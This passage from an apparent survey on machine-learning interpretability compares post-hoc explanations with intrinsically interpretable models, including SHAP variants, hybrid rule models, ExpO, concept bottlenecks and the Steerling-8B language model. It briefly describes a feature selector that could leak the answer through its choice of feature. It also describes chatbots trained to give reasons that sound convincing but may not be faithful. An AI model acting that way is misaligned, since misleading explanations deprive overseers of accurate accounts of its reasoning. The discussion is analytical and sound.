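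A bank whose model uses 30 features could show its staff 30 curves, and perhaps some of the 435 heat maps for pairs of features. An interaction between three features doesn't fit on a flat plot. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) says that an index with a separate number for every set of features is unsuitable for interpretability, and proposes low-order n-Shapley values as a simpler alternative.

Most of these terms may be negligible in practice. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) reports that, in one experiment, only a few interactions in a trained network were salient and most were close to zero. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used a related measure of interaction to explain a language model's judgements of film reviews between 256 and 512 words long. About 200 terms were enough to match the fidelity of the full explanation. That is a tiny fraction of the possible terms, but still more than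 most people would read to understand the judgement of one review.

### How much interaction do trained models contain?

Bordt and von Luxburg measure the interaction in a model by the average size of its terms' feature sets, with large terms counting for more:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sum_S |S|\cdot|f_S(x_S)|\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sum_S |f_S(x_S)|\big]}.$$

An additive model without interactions scores 1. The function $x_1 + 2x_2 + 4x_1x_2$ scores (1 + 2 + 8)/7, or about 1.6.

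They compared four types of model: an additive model without interactions, gradient-boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which decides a case by looking at the most similar past cases. The four datasets had between 4 and 10 features. Two came from the Californian census, one was on credit risk and one was on flowers. The additive model was fairly accurate on all four, though at least one model with interactions usually did slightly better on the more complex datasets. The amount of interaction varied widely, and some models had more than their accuracy seemed to require. The nearest-neighbour classifier had a very high degree of interaction but tended to be less accurate than the additive model.

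This suggests that much of the interaction in a trained model may not help prediction. An explanation still has to include it, because it aims to describe the model that makes the decisions. A bank that can choose its model could avoid the problem by using the additive one.

The researchers had to use small datasets because they evaluated every set of features and because high-order interactions are hard to estimate. They tested how hard estimation is with artificial checkerboard functions, which consist of a single interaction. With enough samples, they could estimate an interaction between three features precisely. They could reliably detect one between seven features, but estimating it precisely would have taken a prohibitive number of samples. Using too few samples also produced spurious lower-order interactions, so an explanation may include terms that the model doesn't contain.

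### Training the additive model directly

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, approach the connection from the other side and train additive models from which people can read Shapley values at once. Ordinary training doesn't determine whether a main effect or a pair term should carry a given effect. InstaSHAP resolves this by hiding random sets of features during training. If $S$ is the set of visible features and $f(x;S)$ the average output given their values, training minimises

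$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\Big(f(x;S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le k} \phi_T(x_T)\Big)^2\right].$$

A term $\phi_T$ contributes to the prediction only when all its features are visible. When only $x_1$ is visible, the model must predict as well as it can from the main effect of $x_1$, which keeps that effect out of the pair terms. After training, a single pass through the model yields all the terms, and dividing each equally among its features gives the Shapley values. On artificial data with ten features, these values were more accurate than those of FastSHAP, a network that learns to output Shapley values for another model.

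Enouen and Liu also compared additive models with neural networks on real data. The figures are errors for bicycle hire and accuracies for the other tasks.

| Task | Additive, no interactions | Additive, with interactions | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly demand for hired bicycles (error) | 17.4% | 6.23% | 6.59% |
| Tree species in a forest area | 72.4% | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Bird species in photographs | 33.2% | 46.8% | 65.0% |
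| Bird family in photographs | 53.7% | 66.8% | 81.8% |

For bicycle hire, 20 of the 377 possible terms of up to three features were enough. One important term combines the hour with whether it is a working day, since commuters create peaks that disappear at weekends. The forest model used 50 terms of up to five features. For the photographs, the additive models summed contributions from single image patches or from blocks of up to three by three patches, and performed far worse than the network.

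Enouen and Liu argue that neither additive models nor SHAP can represent interactions larger than their order allows. They therefore propose testing SHAP by checking whether an additive model without interactions can match the black box on a given dataset. If it can, people can generally trust the SHAP values on that dataset; otherwise they should be wary.

The test is useful as a warning, but passing it proves less than Enouen and Liu suggest. Two equally accurate models can compute different functions, so it is safer to check whether the additive model reproduces the black box's outputs, which they mention as an alternative. Even that check isn't enough for the observational SHAP values they study. With correlated features, the function $x_1 + x_2$ passes perfectly because it is additive, yet its observational Shapley values mix the two features. Failing the test is also ambiguous, since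 Enouen and Liu acknowledge that a different additive design might have done better on the birds.

A model can also have Shapley values built in without being readable. In *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025) train a network that computes a number for each feature and adds these numbers to get its prediction. Training pushes the numbers towards the Shapley values of the network's own output. On 25 datasets, the best version performed about as well as leading tree-based methods. Its explanation is intrinsic by source, because it is part of the computation. But a network that nobody can read computes the number for income from all the features, whereas the main effect of income in InstaSHAP depends on income alone.

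### From SHAP to an additive model

Bordt and von Luxburg's sequence shows that a standard post-hoc explanation and a standard interpretable model can be two settings of one parameter. If a network computes an additive function, SHAP values for enough applicants reveal all its curves. If it computes a function with interactions between pairs of features, the order-2 values do the same. Like the linear surrogate for the network with 20,002 hidden units, the sequence doesn't show how a network arrives at its outputs. The n-Shapley values therefore connect the two families by complexity but don't remove the difference in source.

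Extending an explanation can also take it further from the model. For example, a network might add 100 points to an applicant's risk score if all ten warning signs are present, and nothing otherwise. An analyst explains the score of an applicant with all ten, and represents a sign's absence by the value it has for an applicant with none. The order 1 explanation gives each sign 10 points, which implies that five signs would add 50. The order 2 explanation gives each sign −40 points and each pair about 11, which implies that five signs would add about −89. The network actually adds 0 for five signs, so the longer explanation is further off.

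Faith-Shap avoids this problem because its terms fit $v$ as closely as possible over all sets of features, so a higher order can't make the overall fit worse. *shapiq* (2024) compares such indices, and in its experiments just adding pairs improved strongly on plain Shapley values. But where larger interactions dominated, good explanations needed a higher order.

The last explanation in the sequence is exact for every function, because any function can be written as an additive model that includes interactions of every size. But an exact explanation isn't necessarily readable. For a network with 30 features and many strong interactions, it would have a billion terms and be as unreadable for the bank as the network itself.

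A function with a long decomposition isn't necessarily hard to understand, either. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that people can explain a nearest-neighbour decision by showing the past cases behind it, however many interactions the classifier contains. The rule about ten warning signs fits in one sentence. Its decomposition has only one term if the analyst uses an applicant with no warning signs as the baseline, but 1,023 terms besides the constant if the analyst averages over applicants and the signs are independent.

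## Do partly interpretable systems fill the gap between the two?

The n-Shapley values connect the two families through explanations of increasing length. Other researchers have built working systems that combine features of both families, and some describe these as points on a continuum. But a system between the two kinds may be a mixture of readable and unreadable parts, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, or it may be intermediate, so that the same part gradually becomes easier to read.

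### Rules for some applicants, a network for the rest

Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, combine an interpretable model with an already trained black box. They reason that even if the black box is the best model overall, a simpler one may do just as well on the easy cases. A bank could approve anyone with no late payments and a debt ratio below 20 percent, refuse anyone with more than one late payment and a ratio above 40 percent, and use its black box for everyone else.

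Wang and Lin define the transparency of such a hybrid as the share of cases that the interpretable model handles. If the rules settle 600 of 1,000 applications, transparency is 0.6. A black box on its own has a transparency of 0, and an interpretable model on its own has a transparency of 1. The training algorithm looks for the rules that minimise a weighted sum, which for weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ has the form

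$$\text{error} + \theta_1 \cdot \text{number of conditions} - \theta_2 \cdot \text{transparency}.$$

The algorithm needs only the true outcomes and the black box's predictions, so the owner of the black box can keep its workings secret. The rules are trained to predict repayment rather than to imitate the network, so they aren't a surrogate. Suppose the network is right about 900 of the 1,000 applicants. Of the 600 applicants whom the rules cover, the network is right about 560 and the rules are right about 555. The hybrid is then right about 895 of the 1,000. The bank gets a readable reason for 60 percent of its decisions and loses half a percentage point of accuracy. By varying the weights, Wang and Lin trace a curve of the best available compromises between a pure black box and a fully interpretable model.

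Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, say they explore "the continuum between the two philosophies". They also explain why a hybrid might beat the black box alone. In their toy example, a complex model colours each of 36 squares in one of two colours, giving $2^{36}$ possible patterns. If a simple model instead gives a single colour to each of four blocks of four squares, there are only 20 separate squares and four blocks to colour, so the number of patterns drops to $2^{24}$. With fewer patterns to choose from, the algorithm is less likely to pick one that fits the training data by chance.

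Ferry and colleagues turn this into a bound on the risk of error, assuming that a perfect hybrid exists. The bound is tightest at a transparency between 0 and 1, which is higher with more training data and lower with a more complex black box. They warn that the bound is too loose to predict the best transparency in practice. Their algorithm, HybridCORELS, extends the CORELS method for finding short rule lists and lets users control the transparency directly. In their experiments it performed as well as the black box alone, and sometimes better.

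HybridCORELS can learn its rules before or after the black box is trained. Rules learned afterward are post-hoc in timing but intrinsic in source, because they make the decisions for the applicants they cover.

A hybrid is a mixture of explained and unexplained decisions. Its transparency can vary continuously, but each applicant gets either a complete rule or no explanation. If the bank raises transparency from 0.6 to 0.7, another 100 applicants get a readable reason, and the network's decisions about the remaining 300 are as obscure as before.

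Two hybrids can make exactly the same decisions and still differ in transparency, because when the rules and the network agree about a group of applicants, the bank can send that group to either one. The measure also ignores the length of the rule set. Three rules and three thousand rules could both cover 60 percent of applicants, so Wang and Lin count the conditions separately.

### Networks trained to be easier to explain

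Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, change the black box itself. Their method, ExpO, adds a penalty to ordinary training:

$$\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\mathcal{L}(f, x_i, y_i) + \gamma\, \mathcal{R}(f, x_i)\big).$$

The first term measures prediction error. The second, $\mathcal{R}$, is the average squared error of a linear surrogate that the program fits around each applicant, much as LIME does. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce both errors.

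If $\gamma$ is zero, the network is an ordinary one. As $\gamma$ grows, the network becomes closer to linear around each applicant. If the fit became perfect in overlapping neighbourhoods, the same linear formula would have to hold in all of them, and the network would compute a linear model. Han and colleagues proved that no choice of linear surrogate can remove the distance between a network and the class of linear models. ExpO is designed to reduce that distance by changing the network.

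On seven regression datasets and one dataset on hospital deaths, the error of local explanations generally fell by a quarter or more, and often by over half. The networks predicted about as well as before, and better on a few datasets. For one example from a house price dataset, the error of LIME's explanation fell from 1.15 to 0.02, and the number of features with a non-zero weight after rounding fell from 11 to 7.

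Plumb and colleagues also ran a user study with 60 people recruited online. Participants had to raise a model's predicted house price into a target range by changing one feature at a time. After each change, they saw a new explanation of how much each further change should add to the prediction. They worked with an ordinary network and an ExpO network side by side, starting from the same house. The researchers hid the feature names so that participants couldn't rely on knowledge of the housing market.

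Plumb and colleagues excluded six participants who had taken an extreme number of steps in some round. The remaining 54 needed 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the ordinary one. Of these, 28 found the ExpO network's explanations more useful, 11 preferred the ordinary network's and 15 had no preference. A simple program that followed only the explanations also finished sooner with ExpO.

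This is decent evidence that the penalty helps people steer a model. But the task rewards predicting the effect of small changes, which is exactly what the penalty optimises. It doesn't test whether participants could notice that the network relied on something it shouldn't. Some participants even preferred the ordinary network because it was quicker, probably thanks to erratic outputs that sometimes jumped into the target range by luck.

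ExpO comes closer to filling the gap than a hybrid does, because it changes the network's behaviour by degrees, potentially for every applicant. But it brings the network closer to a linear model, which isn't the same as making it readable. Plumb and colleagues note that LIME has trouble explaining small decision trees. A tree's output jumps at each threshold, so an easily read tree may be further from linear than a large, smooth network. ExpO training also improves the fidelity of the network's explanation, but that explanation still comes from a surrogate.

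### Weights that change with the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, build the resemblance to a linear model into the network's structure. In its basic form, a self-explaining neural network computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x).$$

Each $h_i(x)$ measures how strongly an understandable concept is present, and $\theta_i(x)$ is its weight, which a neural network calculates separately for each input. For tabular data with meaningful features, the concepts can be the features themselves. For images, the network learns its own concepts, and researchers illustrate each one with the training examples that activate it most. In a model of handwritten digits, one concept seemed to represent the diagonal stroke of a 7.

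This form guarantees nothing by itself. Take a model that uses only income. At 40 thousand the weight is 0.4, so income adds 16 points. At 41 thousand the weight is 0.38, so income adds 15.58. The explanation shows a positive weight for income, yet a raise would lower the score. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that without further constraints their model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. They therefore penalise the gap between the weights and the model's actual slopes,

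$$\big\|\nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\top} J_h(x)\big\|,$$

where $J_h$ describes how the concepts respond to small changes in the input. In the income example, the weight is 0.4 and the slope is about −0.4, so the penalty is about 0.8.

A parameter $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. On the handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11 percent without the penalty and 98.7 percent at the strongest setting. The explanations also varied much less between similar inputs than those of LIME, SHAP and other post-hoc methods. But the fixed structure may limit accuracy. On a breast cancer dataset, Plumb and colleagues trained a network with ExpO that was significantly more accurate than a self-explaining network, though slightly harder to explain. When they raised ExpO's penalty until the two were about equally accurate, the ExpO network was easier to explain.

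Self-explaining networks are intermediate in one respect, since $\lambda$ gradually changes how far people can trust the weights. Unlike LIME's weights, these are also part of the computation that produces the prediction. But they are still local. Suppose a score equals an applicant's income or savings, whichever is larger. When income is larger, the weights are 1 for income and 0 for savings, which match the slopes, so there is no penalty. An applicant whose savings are just below their income would therefore see a weight of 0 for savings, even though the score would rise once their savings exceeded their income. To find out where the weights change, someone would have to read the network that computes them, which is an ordinary black box.

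### Predicting through named concepts

When a network learns its own concepts, people have to work out afterwards what each one means. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from concepts that already have names. In their main example, one network takes a knee x-ray and predicts ten findings, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space, and a second model grades the arthritis from these findings alone. A radiologist who disagrees about a bone spur can overwrite the finding and see how the grade changes. Researchers had tried similar designs by 2009, but networks trained directly on the final answer soon became more accurate.

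Koh and colleagues train the two parts together by minimising

$$\text{task error} + \lambda \cdot \text{concept error}.$$

When $\lambda$ is close to zero, this is ordinary training, and the middle layer represents whatever helps produce the final answer. When $\lambda$ is very large, the first network learns the concepts without regard to the task.

On a scale of arthritis grades from 0 to 3, the typical error was 0.418 with the bottleneck and 0.441 without it. When the researchers replaced two of the predicted findings with the correct ones, the error fell to about 0.3. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour as concepts, the bottleneck models were less accurate than an ordinary network, which misclassified 17.5 percent of the birds. The jointly trained bottleneck misclassified 19.9 percent, and a bottleneck that learned its concepts first misclassified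 24.3 percent.

Koh and colleagues also used linear probes, a post-hoc method, to try to recover the concepts from ordinary networks. The probes got about 9 percent of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3 percent for the bottleneck. An ordinary network can evidently do its task well without representing human concepts in an easily extracted form.

The strongest evidence for a continuum comes from an x-ray model with a very small $\lambda$. When the researchers replaced its predicted findings with the true ones, its error rose slightly. A unit in the middle layer was still labeled "bone spur", but its value no longer indicated one. How well the labels match the values therefore varies by degrees with $\lambda$, and in this respect a concept bottleneck falls between the two kinds.

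The x-ray model built by Koh and colleagues combines interpretable and opaque parts, because nobody can read how its first network detects a bone spur. Even the step from findings to grade was a small three-layer neural network. A linear model in its place was about as accurate but benefited less from corrections to the findings, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu (2021) applied post-hoc methods to concept bottlenecks and concluded that the learned concepts don't correspond to anything meaningful in the input. This evidence needs some caution, since Bilodeau and colleagues found that no attribution method they tested clearly beat chance on images. But there is an independent reason to expect the problem with the birds, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes. A network could therefore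 recognise a crow by its beak and accurately predict that its wings are black without looking at them.

### Adding concepts after training

Concept labels are expensive, and a bank or hospital may already have a network it wants to keep. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, add the bottleneck to a trained network. For each concept, such as stripes, they collect 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and find the direction in the network's activations that best separates the two groups. They measure how far each image lies along every direction and fit a sparse linear model that predicts the answer from these measurements.

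The concepts may leave out something the task requires. A second version therefore adds a residual, a term $r$ that uses all of the activations $f(x)$:

$$\text{prediction} = g(\text{concepts}) + r(f(x)).$$

Training fixes $g$ first, so $r$ only learns what the concepts miss.

| Task | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
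| Photographs, 100 classes | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| Bird species | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Skin lesions, first dataset | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions, second dataset | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The figures for photographs and birds are accuracies. For skin lesions, they measure how well a model ranks malignant cases above benign ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' statement that their method doesn't sacrifice performance is roughly true only with the residual. They also describe the eight concepts as matching the original network on both skin datasets, but on the second the score drops from 0.821 to 0.736. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still lists lower performance as one of the two main challenges for concept bottlenecks, along with the work of labelling.

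The residual recovers most of the accuracy, but *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) points out that it makes the model less faithful to its bottleneck. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reply that the residual changes the answer only when the concepts alone would give a wrong one. In those cases, however, the concepts don't explain the model's answer. Koh and colleagues had already warned that such a side channel makes corrections less reliable. If a doctor changes one concept by hand, the residual may still contain the old information about it.

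*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) counts these bottlenecks as post-hoc methods and also says that they turn a network into an interpretable model. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the concepts are added after training but then help to compute the answer. With a residual, every prediction is the sum of a readable part and an unreadable part, which is a finer mixture than the hybrid of rules and network, where the applicants fall into two groups.

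### Changing the model to suit the explanation

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, compare post-hoc and intrinsic interpretability to the particle and wave theories of light, which seemed irreconcilable until physicists found a better theory. They object that many intrinsic designs constrain only part of a network and that post-hoc methods offer no guarantees. They describe three emerging alternatives, each of which trains a general-purpose network with explanation in mind.

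One approach, which ExpO takes, is to train the model until a particular explanation method becomes faithful. In other versions, a second network selects the features that the predictor may see. But the selector might learn to show the predictor only income whenever the bank should approve a loan and only debts whenever it should refuse. The predictor could then be right every time based on which feature it received, regardless of that feature's value.

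Another approach trains the model so that faithfulness is easy to measure. To check whether a word mattered, researchers can remove it and see whether the prediction changes. But texts with gaps are rare in an ordinary language model's training data, so its output may change because the text is unusual, not because the word mattered. If training includes texts with randomly hidden words, the test becomes meaningful, and a program can search for the explanation that scores best on it. Researchers have done this with RoBERTa and GPT-2 without altering their architecture. The search is difficult because a text of 50 words has about $10^{15}$ possible subsets of words.

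In the last approach, the model states its reasons in words, as chatbots do. Madsen and colleagues call such models self-explaining, although these models have little in common with Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining networks. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues saw little evidence that the stated reasons were faithful. People write and rate the explanations used in training, but they can't see how a model reaches its answers, so the training rewards whatever sounds convincing.

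The first two approaches can place a model between the two kinds, because training can gradually increase faithfulness or the ability to measure it. The third doesn't narrow the gap without further checks, because the same black box produces both the explanation and the answer.

### Language models with built-in concepts

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* groups intrinsic designs under five principles, including named concepts, separate expert modules and sparse connections. The survey counts models with side channels as intrinsic, but says that they "blur this line" between the intrinsic and post-hoc paradigms. It notes that developers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale.

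*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in August 2026 by the developer Guide Labs, presents a model with eight billion parameters called Steerling-8B. It learns mainly by filling in hidden words. Just before the output layer, a concept module splits the model's internal state into parts, so that the score $\ell_y$ of each possible next word $y$ is a sum:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y).$$

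Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is a residual that no concept accounts for. If the concept "football" contributes 5 points to the score of the word "goal", removing that contribution lowers the score by exactly 5.

The main obstacle was the lack of labels. Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short passages, then condensed about 500 million tags into more than 33,000 concepts. It trained another model to apply these concepts to over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It then trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens, followed by 150 billion more with additional code and mathematics.

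The concept module makes up 4 percent of the parameters. To measure its effect on performance, Guide Labs trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module caused a small loss that did not grow with scale, while the share of the prediction that passed through the concepts increased. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average for similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The scaling experiment is the better evidence, because the benchmark comparison can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training.

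Guide Labs designed Steerling-8B this way because ordinary training doesn't guarantee the link between explanation and prediction that post-hoc methods depend on. It also doesn't require the output to remain sensible when part of the input is missing. In this model, the labels give the variables their meaning, the sum ties them to the output, and training on hidden words prepares the model for missing input.

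Guide Labs defines inherent interpretability by five conditions. The explanatory variables must take part in the computation, the explanation must predict the effect of changing them to within a tolerance $\xi$, and training must have covered such changes. The human descriptions must fit what the variables encode, and the variables must account for at least a share $\zeta$ of the prediction. Both thresholds are adjustable, so a model whose concepts account for 70 percent of its predictions could be inherently interpretable at $\zeta = 0.5$ but not at $\zeta = 0.9$.

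The architecture guarantees that the sum is exact, but not that the concepts are named correctly. If the variable for "sports" also encodes gender, a reader who sees "sports" will misunderstand what influenced the output. Guide Labs trains against this problem and tests for it, much as others have to test the features that a sparse autoencoder finds after training. The remaining 96 percent of the parameters, which determine how active each concept is, are as hard to interpret as those in any language model. Guide Labs says explicitly that meeting its definition doesn't guarantee an understanding of the whole model.

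Steerling-8B is thus a mixture of concepts and a residual, whose shares of a word's score can vary from word to word. The shares also depend on how they are calculated. If the concepts add 10 points to a word's score and the residual subtracts 4, the score is 6. The concepts then account for 167 percent of the score, or 71 percent of all the points added and subtracted.

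## How can the complexity of an explanation be measured?

If post-hoc explanations and intrinsically interpretable models form a continuum, their scores on a common scale of complexity should overlap, and where an explanation came from should not matter when comparing explanations that are equally complex and equally faithful. If the two families differ in kind, there should be a gap between their scores, or some other difference between explanations with the same scores.

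Overlap in complexity alone does little to show that post-hoc explanations and interpretable models form one continuum. A depth-three tree that makes the loan decisions and a depth-three surrogate for the network get about the same score on any sensible measure of size, and Rudin would not dispute that. We also need to consider fidelity. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of formulas for the properties of explanations, treats an interpretable model $f$ as its own explanation, $E(f) = f$, which makes its fidelity perfect by definition. If we plot complexity against fidelity error, intrinsically interpretable models all lie on the line where the error is zero. Post-hoc explanations can lie anywhere, including on that line, as the exact linear surrogate for the network with 20,002 hidden units does. The question is whether explanations just off the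 line are almost as good as those on it.

### Counting parts

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) defines the complexity of an explanation as the amount of information in the model that serves as the explanation. Herman's example is a decision tree 40 levels deep, which a researcher cuts off at level 10 because nobody could understand the whole tree. If both trees were full, the cut would reduce the number of leaves from about a trillion to 1,024.

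Herman calls an explanation descriptive if it is as faithful as its form and size allow, and persuasive if it gives up some fidelity to suit the reader. Cutting the tree is persuasive in this sense. Herman worries that persuasive explanations do better in user studies, since people tend to trust whatever matches their expectations. This is a good reason to measure complexity without relying on anyone's opinion of the explanation.

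Herman gives no formula for the amount of information, and in practice most researchers count parts. A full tree of depth 3 has seven tests and eight leaves, but a single decision uses only three conditions. Different counts can rank the same two trees differently. A lopsided tree of depth 5 with seven leaves is simpler than the full tree of depth 3 if we count leaves, but more complex if we count the conditions on the longest path.

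Subhash and colleagues list several complexity measures for sets of rules, including the number of rules, the length of the longest rule, the total number of conditions and the number of distinct concepts. For linear models, researchers usually count the non-zero weights. Subhash and colleagues define complexity as the mental effort an explanation requires, but they find that the formulas essentially measure size and tend to be specific to one type of explanation.

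Counts can therefore rank both families together if the explanations have the same form. Surrogate trees and trees that make decisions fall on one scale, and the two groups overlap completely. But counting doesn't establish how many weights are as complex as one leaf, so it can't rank the pairs that Räz leaves unranked. The result also depends on how the bank records its data. A tree that refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs needs ten tests, but if the bank stores the number of warning signs as a feature, the tree needs only one.

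### Entropy and the Gini index

A count of features treats a tiny attribution like a huge one. Subhash and colleagues describe an alternative by Bhatt and colleagues that first turns the attributions into shares of the total and then computes their entropy:

$$p_i = \frac{|\Phi_i|}{\sum_j |\Phi_j|}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

If three features have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. The entropy is 2 bits if four features have equal shares, and zero if one feature has the entire share.

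The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of incomes, captures much the same idea in the opposite direction. With the $n$ shares sorted from smallest to largest,

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i - n - 1)\, p_{(i)}.$$

The Gini index is 0 when all features have equal shares of the attribution and approaches 1 when a few features out of many have all of it, so a higher value means a simpler explanation. Shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give about 0.17. If the model also has 97 features with an attribution of zero, the index rises to 0.975, while the entropy stays at 1.5 bits. The Gini index is therefore a poor way to compare explanations of models with different numbers of features.

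Both measures work for readable models too. In the bank's linear score, income contributed 16 points, late payments −16 and the debt ratio −9, so the entropy is about 1.54 bits. But these contributions are relative to an applicant with zero income, no late payments and no debt. If we compare the applicant with a typical one who has the same income and debt ratio but no late payments, only the late payments contribute and the entropy is zero, even though the model and the decision are the same.

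Entropy can rank attributions from both families, but it depends on the baseline, and an overlap in scores is very little evidence that the families are alike. For example, the two income models that moved in opposite directions each got a single attribution of +10, so both explanations have an entropy of zero. Subhash and colleagues also caution that entropy may not match what people find complex.

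Lowering an explanation's complexity doesn't always reduce its fidelity. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, trained two neural networks to recognise the decade of a simulated global temperature map and scored several attribution methods on five properties. Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input and a method that passes the prediction backward through the layers did well on both faithfulness and complexity. Plain gradients and their smoothed versions did worse on both. When one method is better on both properties, choosing it requires no trade-off, so the trade-off applies only among the best explanations available.

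### Short explanations of single decisions

A measure of complexity can also start from the model's behaviour instead of a finished list of attributions. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen, Rudin and colleagues, 2024) defines the Sparse Explanation Value, or SEV, for a single decision by any classifier. It compares the applicant with a reference, such as the typical values among people whom the model classifies as low-risk. SEV− is the smallest number of the applicant's features that must change to their reference values to reverse the decision. SEV+ is the smallest number of the reference's features that must change to the applicant's values to produce the decision.

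In their example, an applicant rents, wants to borrow more than 10,000 and has a high-school education. The reference applicant has a mortgage, wants to borrow between 5,000 and 10,000 and has a bachelor's degree. If the reference applicant asked for the larger loan, that change alone would make the model predict a high risk, so SEV+ is 1. If the renter asked for the smaller loan, the model would still predict a high risk unless the renter also had a mortgage or a bachelor's degree, so SEV− is 2.

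Sun and colleagues computed both values for four models on a German dataset with 20 features for predicting credit risk.

| Model | Accuracy | Average SEV+ | Average SEV− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, trained to use few features | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| Linear, without that restriction | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| Neural network | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.58 |
| Boosted trees | 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.58 |

All the averages are below 2. On SEV−, the neural network and the boosted trees fall between the two linear models, which differ by 0.45, so a model's family alone doesn't determine how short its explanations are. Explanations are not always this short, though, since a boosted-tree model had an average SEV− of about 4 on FICO's credit data.

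A model's size can also be a poor guide to the length of its explanations. On census data about income, a linear model with 88 percent of its weights at zero had an average SEV+ of 1.95. Sun and colleagues then trained a linear model with an extra penalty for long explanations, which had no zero weights but an average SEV+ of exactly 1. This second model is far more complex by its number of nonzero weights but simpler by SEV+.

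These results support the continuum view better than entropy does, because an SEV explanation is a true statement about the model. A program finds it by running the model on altered applications, and the method is the same for a linear model and a network. The paper calls such explanations "completely faithful", which is a notable concession from a group that includes Rudin. But each explanation covers only one decision, so a network could have a one-feature reason for every refusal and still be far too complicated for anyone to understand as a whole.

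SEV depends on the reference. The bank's linear model gave a score of 41 to an applicant with an income of 40 thousand, two late payments and a debt ratio of 30 percent, and approval requires 45. If the reference has no late payments, changing that one feature raises the score to 57, so SEV− is 1. If the reference has two late payments, like the applicant, but an income of 46 thousand and a debt ratio of 20 percent, changing the income alone raises the score to 43.4 and changing the debt ratio alone raises it to 44. The applicant needs both changes, so SEV− is 2.

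A short, true explanation may also be unhelpful. For one defendant in the COMPAS data, a method called DiCE found that a boosted-tree model would stop predicting a new offence if the number of juvenile crimes rose from one to five. Sun and colleagues call this nonsensical and prefer their own method's explanation, in which the number of prior crimes falls from two to one. Their explanation is more useful to the defendant, but the model does make the prediction that DiCE reported, and an auditor would want to know that.

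### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) add a third quantity, coverage, which is the size of the region a surrogate describes. They draw a sphere around the case to be explained and fit a surrogate to 2,000 points inside it. They can move from a local explanation to a global one by increasing the radius.

They tested this on a neural network that separates two interlocking half-moons of points. As they shrank the sphere, the fidelity of a linear surrogate rose and then levelled off, and the weight of one feature changed from positive to negative. An analyst who tried only one radius would not have known that the sign depended on it. With decision trees as surrogates, smaller regions needed smaller trees. Users can therefore fix any two of complexity, fidelity and coverage and see what they can achieve on the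 third.

A surrogate of a given size can usually achieve higher fidelity in a smaller region, but not always. Suppose a network refuses 5 percent of applicants. The surrogate "approve everyone" has 95 percent fidelity over the whole population. In a small region where the network refuses half of the applicants, the same surrogate has only 50 percent fidelity, and even a better one of the same size may not reach 95 percent.

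Coverage complicates the test between the two views. A linear model that makes the loan decisions is its own explanation for every applicant. A LIME surrogate with the same number of weights may agree with a network in 99 percent of nearby cases and fail everywhere else. The two explanations have equal complexity and nearly equal fidelity, but they differ in coverage, and that difference shouldn't be attributed to the surrogate's post-hoc origin. A fair comparison therefore has to hold coverage fixed as well. One path through a decision tree also has limited coverage, since it is exact but applies only to the applicants who reach that leaf.

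All three quantities apply to both families, although measuring complexity still requires one of the counts described above. Coverage also depends on how distance is measured. To draw a sphere around a loan applicant, for example, someone has to decide how large a difference in income is equivalent to a difference of one late payment.

### The explanation gap

For images, even a good count of important pixels misses something. If we shuffle the pixels of a saliency map, its entropy stays the same, but the outline of a dog turns into noise. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, therefore measure how fine-grained a map is. They break it down into waves of different frequencies, as an audio engineer does with sound, and compute the average frequency:

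$$\mathrm{EF}(e) = \int \omega \, S_e(\omega)\, d\omega.$$

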